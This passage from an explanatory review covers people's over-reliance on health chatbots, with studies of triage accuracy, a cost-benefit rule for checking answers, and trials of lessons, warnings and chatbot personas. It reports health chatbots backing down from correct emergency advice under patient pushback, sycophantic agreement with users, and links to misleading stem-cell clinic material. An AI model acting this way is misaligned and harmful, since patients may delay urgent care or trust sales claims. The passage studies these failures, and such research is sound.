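| Right action at the final stage, no instruction | 59.7% | 62.9% |
| Right action at the final stage, with instruction | 80.6% | 85.5% |
| Urgent cases missed, no instruction | 15.7% | 19.6% |
| Urgent cases missed, with instruction | 9.8% | 13.7% |

When the 11 models should have asked for more information, they did so on average only 19% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often, they recommended non-urgent care instead. This worsens the problem in the trial by Bean and colleagues, because users leave out symptoms and chatbots often give advice without asking about them.

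The scoring may exaggerate the weakness. It assigned one action to each answer, but chatbots often combine several. When asked about dizziness, for example, GPT-5.5 advised sitting down, listed the signs of a stroke and ended with questions. Hua and colleagues also limited answers to about 225 words, which they found might have cut off a final question in 9% of outputs. In the retest by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free answers included at least one question to the patient, and 60% made more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report.

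Longer conversations bring other risks. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of three health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India, using simulated patients. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then backed down. The developers fixed this problem, but measures of user satisfaction would have rewarded it, much as app-store ratings reward a pleasant experience. Bean and colleagues found, however, that simulated patients poorly predicted how real people fared, so real conversations may go wrong less often, or in different ways.

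Accuracy also depends on the subject. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (November 2026) described how six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, answered common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. Private clinics sell stem-cell treatments for these conditions, and the chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from such clinics. A careful user who followed the links could have mistaken a clinic's sales material for confirmation.

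Chatbots' own warnings do little to help readers tell good answers from bad ones. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), a study of mental health questions, Claude Fable 5 advised consulting a professional in 79% of responses and GPT-5.6 Sol in 91%, too often for readers to use the advice to identify which answers to doubt. Statements that the chatbot isn't a doctor have become rare in some model families, falling from 19% of responses for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

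By the best recent estimate, leading chatbots give acceptable triage advice about four times in five when they have the relevant facts, and do worse when they don't. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have come out since these tests and may do better. Many health questions, such as what a word in a test result means, are easier than triage, so the error rate in everyday use is probably lower than one in five. Many of the errors are overly cautious advice, which wastes patients' time but seldom endangers them.

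### When checking pays

The right amount of checking depends on how often the tool is wrong, but also on how good the user is at checking. Checking an answer is worthwhile when:

chance of error × chance that a check catches it × harm avoided > cost of checking

Suppose acting on a wrong answer does 200 units of harm, checking an answer takes time and effort equivalent to 3 units of harm, and a check catches half of all errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, a check prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, it prevents only 1 unit, which is less than the effort it takes. The break-even error rate is 3 / (0.5 × 200) = 3%.

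The next table gives the break-even rate for other users and for a question where a mistake would do ten times as much harm.

| Share of errors that a check catches | Break-even error rate, harm of 200 | Break-even error rate, harm of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 13% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Users who catch few errors have little reason to check. The 13% row uses the share of low-accuracy answers that participants in the second experiment by Shekar and colleagues judged invalid, although they only read the answers and didn't look anything up. If 5% of answers are wrong, a check by such a user prevents 1.3 units of harm but takes effort equivalent to 3 units. Urging this user to check more often would mostly waste their time. Checking would be worth the effort only if they caught more than 30% of errors.

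In the rule, digital skill reduces the effort of checking, while medical knowledge increases the share of errors the user catches. If digital skill cuts the effort from 3 to 1 but the user still catches only 10% of errors, the break-even error rate falls from 15% to 5%. The user then has good reason to check more often, but will still miss 90% of errors.

As tools improve, even capable users have less reason to check their answers. For the user described earlier, who catches half of all errors, checking a tool that is wrong 5% of the time reduces the average loss per answer from 10 units to 8, made up of 5 units of remaining harm and 3 of effort. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, the average loss is 2 units without checking and 4 with it. A sensible user therefore checks the less accurate tool and accepts half of its wrong answers, but doesn't check the more accurate one and so accepts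 all of its wrong answers.

Over-reliance has doubled, because the user now accepts 100% of the tool's wrong answers instead of 50%. But the user now acts on only 1 wrong answer per 100 answers, down from 2.5, and the average loss has fallen from 8 units to 2. An experiment in which people accept nearly every wrong answer from a very accurate tool doesn't, by itself, show that they trust the tool too much.

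A chatbot with a low average error rate can still be wrong often enough on some questions to make checking worthwhile. Suppose it is wrong 0.5% of the time on 90% of questions and 5.5% of the time on the other 10%. The average is 1%, so someone who knows only that figure never checks. Someone who can recognise the riskier questions gains by checking them, because each check prevents 5.5 units of harm on average. Vague descriptions of symptoms and questions about stem-cell treatments may be in this riskier group.

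A check can also lead someone to reject a right answer. With that risk included, checking pays when:

(error rate × catch rate × harm of a wrong answer) − (share of right answers × false-alarm rate × harm of rejecting one) > cost of checking

Suppose a check makes the user reject 5% of right answers, and each rejection does 40 units of harm. When 5% of answers are wrong, the net benefit is 5 − 1.9 = 3.1 units, barely more than the 3 units of effort the check takes. When 1% are wrong, the net benefit is 1 − 1.98, or about −1 unit, so checking does more harm than good even if it takes no effort. Users who are bad at judging sources could therefore be better off accepting a very accurate chatbot's answers than second-guessing them.

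All this assumes that users know roughly how much harm a mistake could do, and they may not. Suppose the person the chatbot told to stay at home with a headache estimates the harm of a mistake at 20 units, when it is really 2,000. If 5% of answers are wrong and a check catches half of the errors, checking would prevent 50 units of harm on average. The person thinks it would prevent only 0.5, so they don't check.

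## How teaching and interface design have fared against over-reliance

Experiments can test the three views more directly than surveys because researchers can assign remedies for over-reliance at random. If literacy protects people, teaching should lead them to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. If habit and presentation matter more, changes to the chatbot should have larger effects than lessons. If the adoption argument is right, a lesson that only makes people more comfortable with chatbots will lead them to use chatbots more and act on more wrong answers.

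### Scoring a remedy

A study of a remedy needs to measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, as *From Text to Trust* (2025) does, because a remedy can reduce one while increasing the other. The table shows an invented example in which a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

| | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
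| No remedy | 80% | 60% | | |
| Lesson that improves judgement | 80% | 45% | 0 | 1.5 |
| Warning that lowers trust in every answer | 65% | 45% | 13.5 | 1.5 |

In a study that showed people only wrong answers, the lesson and the warning would look equally effective. But the warning leads people to reject nine right answers for each wrong one it helps them avoid. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes another common measure, the "switch fraction", or how often people change their answer to match the AI's. It has the same weakness unless researchers calculate it separately for right and wrong advice.

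A trust questionnaire can complement these rates. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed one in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. It has five statements about trust and five about distrust, and the short version has four statements. One statement is "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice." They tested the questionnaire on 385 people in Britain, who read about a patient's symptoms, chose a level of care, saw an AI's advice and chose again.

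Only 146 participants disagreed with the AI at first and so could switch to its advice. Among them, trust scores correlated with switching at 0.35, accounting for about 12% of the variance. Participants completed the questionnaire after their second choice, so switching may itself have raised their ratings. A general tendency to trust technology correlated with switching at only 0.07, which was not significant. This is some evidence against the view that prior trust drives reliance, although trust in chatbots specifically did predict agreement with wrong answers in the trivia experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

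TAIGHA measures how much people trust a piece of advice, not whether the advice deserves that trust, so a high score is not evidence of over-trust. Researchers testing a remedy for over-reliance could use the scale after both right and wrong answers, since a good remedy should widen the gap between the two scores. The scale could also help explain why a remedy failed, because people who still trust a wrong answer need different help from people who distrust it but follow it anyway.

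### What lessons change

*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of two short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions. The 592 participants were Australian adults without a university education who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. One group watched an animation, another viewed images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try).

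| | Animation | Images | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The lower-risk questions included what a blood test measures, and the higher-risk ones included what a particular result means and whether symptoms require seeing a doctor. The lessons made people more selective about what to ask, which is better than making them wary of every use. Neither self-rated digital health literacy nor health literacy was significantly related to the intention to ask higher-risk questions.

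However, the trial measured intentions, and the lessons were about which questions are risky, so some participants may have repeated what they had just learned. In the earlier exposure calculation, the lessons could reduce the number of wrong answers people receive, but the trial didn't test whether people became better at recognising them.

People who avoid asking a chatbot a question also miss any right answers it would have given. If a chatbot gives acceptable triage advice four times in five, 100 people who decide not to ask miss about 80 acceptable answers and 20 unacceptable ones. They are better off if they call a doctor instead, but may not be if they use a search engine, because people who used their normal sources in the trial by Bean and colleagues chose the right action only about as often as chatbot users did. The lessons also reflected what ChatGPT could do in late 2023 and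 early 2024, so their list of risky questions may now be too cautious.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a more technical lesson, in which participants played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, they rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 compared with 51.4), but their trust in AI fell only slightly more (by 0.43 points compared with 0.37). The researchers suggest that trust fell in both groups because both had learned about AI's limitations. If so, hearing about the limitations may have mattered more than learning how the system works.

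Lessons can also improve the answers people get. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained 60 people to write prompts, either in general or with a focus on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Participants ranked items in survival exercises, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After the training, the assistant repeated fewer of their mistakes, but some errors still spread. This approach need not make people lose useful advice, because it works by improving the advice. Its value for health questions depends on whether patients can learn to describe symptoms without steering the chatbot towards their own guess.

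None of these three trials measured how often people accepted right and wrong health answers. Research on AI training for teachers has the same problem. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evidence there rests largely on self-ratings, knowledge tests and interviews. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group, so it cannot show the effect of training. Some evidence from other fields suggests that teaching can reduce over-reliance. Zhou and colleagues cite machine-learning tutorials that did so, but note that the effects of such remedies vary across tasks and users.

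### What European law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act makes AI literacy a legal duty, but only for organisations. The current wording, quoted in *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, requires providers (organisations that develop AI systems) and deployers (those that use them) to take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate the systems on their behalf. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, and the law prescribes no standard course or certificate.

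This wording dates from July 2026. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed abolishing the direct duty on organisations, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it, reworded as a duty to "support" literacy. Parliament had also wanted the Commission and member states to support AI literacy in the wider population, according to its summary of its earlier negotiating position, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The final Article 4 requires the Commission and member states only to help organisations meet their own duty.

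The duty doesn't extend to someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash at home, because the Act's definition of a deployer, reprinted in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons", which could include patients, but Article 4 doesn't require anyone to teach them. A hospital that uses a chatbot must support its staff's AI literacy and take into account the patients on whom it uses the system, but it doesn't have to train them. OpenAI's duty likewise covers its staff but not ChatGPT's users.

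Some clients may be an exception. Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients* reports that the Commission counted some of them among the "other persons" whom organisations should train. But the Commission's guidance predates the amendment and covered people broadly under an organisation's remit, which would not normally include patients. The public may still benefit indirectly, for instance if a trained nurse warns patients about a chatbot's limits. Even for staff, an organisation can comply without measuring whether they accept fewer wrong answers.

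### Warnings about risk

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 384 participants read cards about AI's risks, while the other 116 saw only the usual short warning. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the reply. Some participants read about the general risks of language models and others about risks specific to health. Some also read how the models work. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

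The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (0.45 standard deviations). Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones, while explaining how the models work made no significant difference. Trust fell most among people who knew least about language models. The estimated fall, based on the fitted model, was roughly 0.7 points for those who got neither of the two knowledge questions right and 0.1 for those who got both. Since people with less knowledge had the most trust without the cards, this narrowed the gap in trust, as the protective view would predict.

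The experiment didn't measure whether people accepted right or wrong answers, but the TAIGHA results allow a rough guess at how the cards would affect this. If trust affects reliance as strongly as the correlation of 0.35 suggests, the cards would reduce reliance by 0.45 × 0.35, or about 0.16 standard deviations. People who would otherwise accept half of all advice would accept about 8 percentage points less. If the reduction were the same for right and wrong answers, and nine in ten answers were right, then out of every 100 answers people would reject about seven more right ones and fewer than one more wrong one. The true effect on reliance may be smaller, because the cards changed trust in chatbots generally, which probably predicts behaviour less well than trust in a specific piece of advice.

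Zhou and colleagues hoped the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence did not rise on average, but it did among people with more AI knowledge. A general rise might not have been an improvement, because the people who knew least were the most confident beforehand. In their comments, many participants resolved to verify important information but rarely said what they would check or how.

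Denecke and Gabarron found that shorter disclaimers made people more willing to seek a second opinion in some scenarios but not in others. The scenarios also differed in accuracy and tone, so the survey can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer. Either way, participants already trusted wrong answers less than right ones, and a general warning attached to every answer doesn't help them tell the two apart any better.

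Other additions to an answer have also had mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some ways of showing a model's uncertainty help people rely on it appropriately and others do not. In the experiment in *From Text to Trust*, analyses written by a language model did not significantly change over-reliance or under-reliance. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, bold text was of little help to the dependent users.

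### Who the chatbot appears to be

Changing the apparent source of advice had a much larger effect in a study of community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed mock-ups of four chatbots to 61 of these workers, known as ASHAs, who had an average of 15 years' experience and had never used a chatbot based on a language model. All four bots gave the same advice, but a neutral bot stated it plainly, a peer bot said what most local ASHAs do, a friend-like bot told a story about a fellow ASHA, and a health-department bot cited official guidelines.

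Each ASHA saw four answers and decided whether to follow each one. Low-ambiguity questions, such as when to give a vaccine, had a clear answer in official protocols. In high-ambiguity questions, the protocol conflicted with local realities, for example when a family resists a hospital birth.

| Chatbot | Right advice accepted, low ambiguity | Wrong advice accepted, low ambiguity | Right advice accepted, high ambiguity | Wrong advice accepted, high ambiguity |
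|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% | 55.6% | 85.7% | 53.3% |
| Peer | 86.7% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Friend-like | 75.0% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% |
| Health department | 90.5% | 9.1% | 88.9% | 7.1% |

These percentages come from only 244 decisions, and the 9.1% figure is one wrong answer accepted out of 11. Across both kinds of question, the percentages imply that ASHAs accepted 2 of 25 wrong answers from the health-department bot (95% interval about 2% to 25%), 18 of 33 from the neutral bot and 34 of 36 from the friend-like bot. These differences are still too large to plausibly be due to chance.

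The health-department bot did this without any apparent loss of useful advice. ASHAs accepted 35 of its 39 right answers, compared with 21 of 25 from the neutral bot. But people may be less willing to use it. When ASHAs chose between pairs of bots, they picked the friend-like bot in 53 of its 61 comparisons and the health-department bot in only 11. One ASHA said she could ask the friend-like bot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged.

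Suppose 1,000 ASHAs have one question each, nine in ten answers are right, and, as an extreme assumption, the ASHAs use each bot as often as it won its comparisons. They would accept about 670 right and 82 wrong answers from the friend-like bot, but only about 145 right answers and one wrong one from the health-department bot. The real loss of right answers would probably be much smaller, because someone who prefers one bot may still use another if it is the only one available.

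The official style may have produced this result by making people stop and think. One ASHA told the researchers that it made her slow down and compare the advice with what she already knew. Such a comparison helps only people who know something relevant. The questions came from the ASHAs' own training, whereas a patient at home may have nothing to compare the advice with.

Part of the difference may also come from the bots' claims rather than their tone, because the wrong answers may have been easier to recognise in one form than in another. In the hospital-birth example, the health-department bot attributed to the department a guideline that trained ASHAs could recognise as false. The friend-like bot said a colleague had stopped trying to persuade the family, which was bad advice but could well be true.

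Still, the results support the view that presentation matters. Habitual chatbot use cannot explain them, because the ASHAs were not habitual chatbot users. More experienced and educated ASHAs seemed less likely to follow wrong advice, but the differences were not statistically significant, and a sample of 61 is too small to rule out a real effect.

In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose diagnoses for described symptoms and then heard an AI's recommendation in a human-like or machine-like voice. When the AI contradicted them, they switched in 45.7% of trials, and the voice made no significant difference. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as right or wrong, so that rate does not measure over-reliance. The voice changed only how the advice sounded, whereas the bots in India also changed whom it seemed to come from. But tone alone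 can matter, as warmth increased agreement with wrong answers in the trivia experiment.

A chatbot could also adapt to its user. In the *Adjust for Trust* experiment, an assistant gave highly trusting users an argument for a different answer and distrustful users an argument for its own answer. Over-reliance among the trusting users fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance among the distrustful ones fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. This approach addresses both kinds of error, but the assistant can also argue for a different answer when its own is right, and trusting users may then reject the right answer.

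### When more trust is a benefit

Some designers have tried to raise trust instead of lowering it. *Bridging the health literacy gap through AI chatbot design* (2025) reports two experiments, with 327 and 241 participants, in which people consulted a chatbot that appeared as a bot, a male doctor or a female doctor. Among people who rated their own health literacy as low, both doctor versions increased cognitive trust (belief in the chatbot's ability and reliability), and the female doctor also increased emotional trust. Greater trust was associated with a stronger intention to use the chatbot.

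The effects were significant only for people with low health literacy, which suggests that health literacy protects people from being swayed by appearances. But these results concern trust and intentions, so they don't show whether a doctor's appearance makes people accept more wrong advice. In the experiment by Shekar and colleagues, the "doctor" label did not significantly raise trust in inaccurate answers.

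Raising trust is a benefit when:

share of right answers × extra right answers accepted × good done > share of wrong answers × extra wrong answers accepted × harm done

Here the "extra" terms are the increases in the two acceptance rates. If these are equal, they cancel out and only accuracy and the stakes matter. For a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, more trust helps if accepting a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The limit is 19 times at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99%. More trust is therefore likely to help someone who wants a medical term explained, but it could be dangerous for someone deciding whether chest pain can wait.

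More trust does little for people who already accept almost every right answer, but it could help those who avoid chatbots even for simple questions. In the trial by Ayre and colleagues, people with limited health literacy were less willing than others to ask ChatGPT lower-risk questions, so making the chatbot look like a doctor might help them there. But it would also look like a doctor when they asked about a dangerous symptom, and trusting it more could then harm them.

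Signs of authority may also affect trained and untrained people differently. The official voice seems to have prompted experienced ASHAs to check advice against their training, whereas a doctor-like appearance may give people with little medical knowledge a reason not to check. Researchers could test this by measuring people's health literacy, then randomly assigning them official, doctor-like or neutral versions of the same right and wrong answers. If this explanation is correct, the official version would reduce acceptance of wrong answers only among people who knew enough to recognise the mistake.
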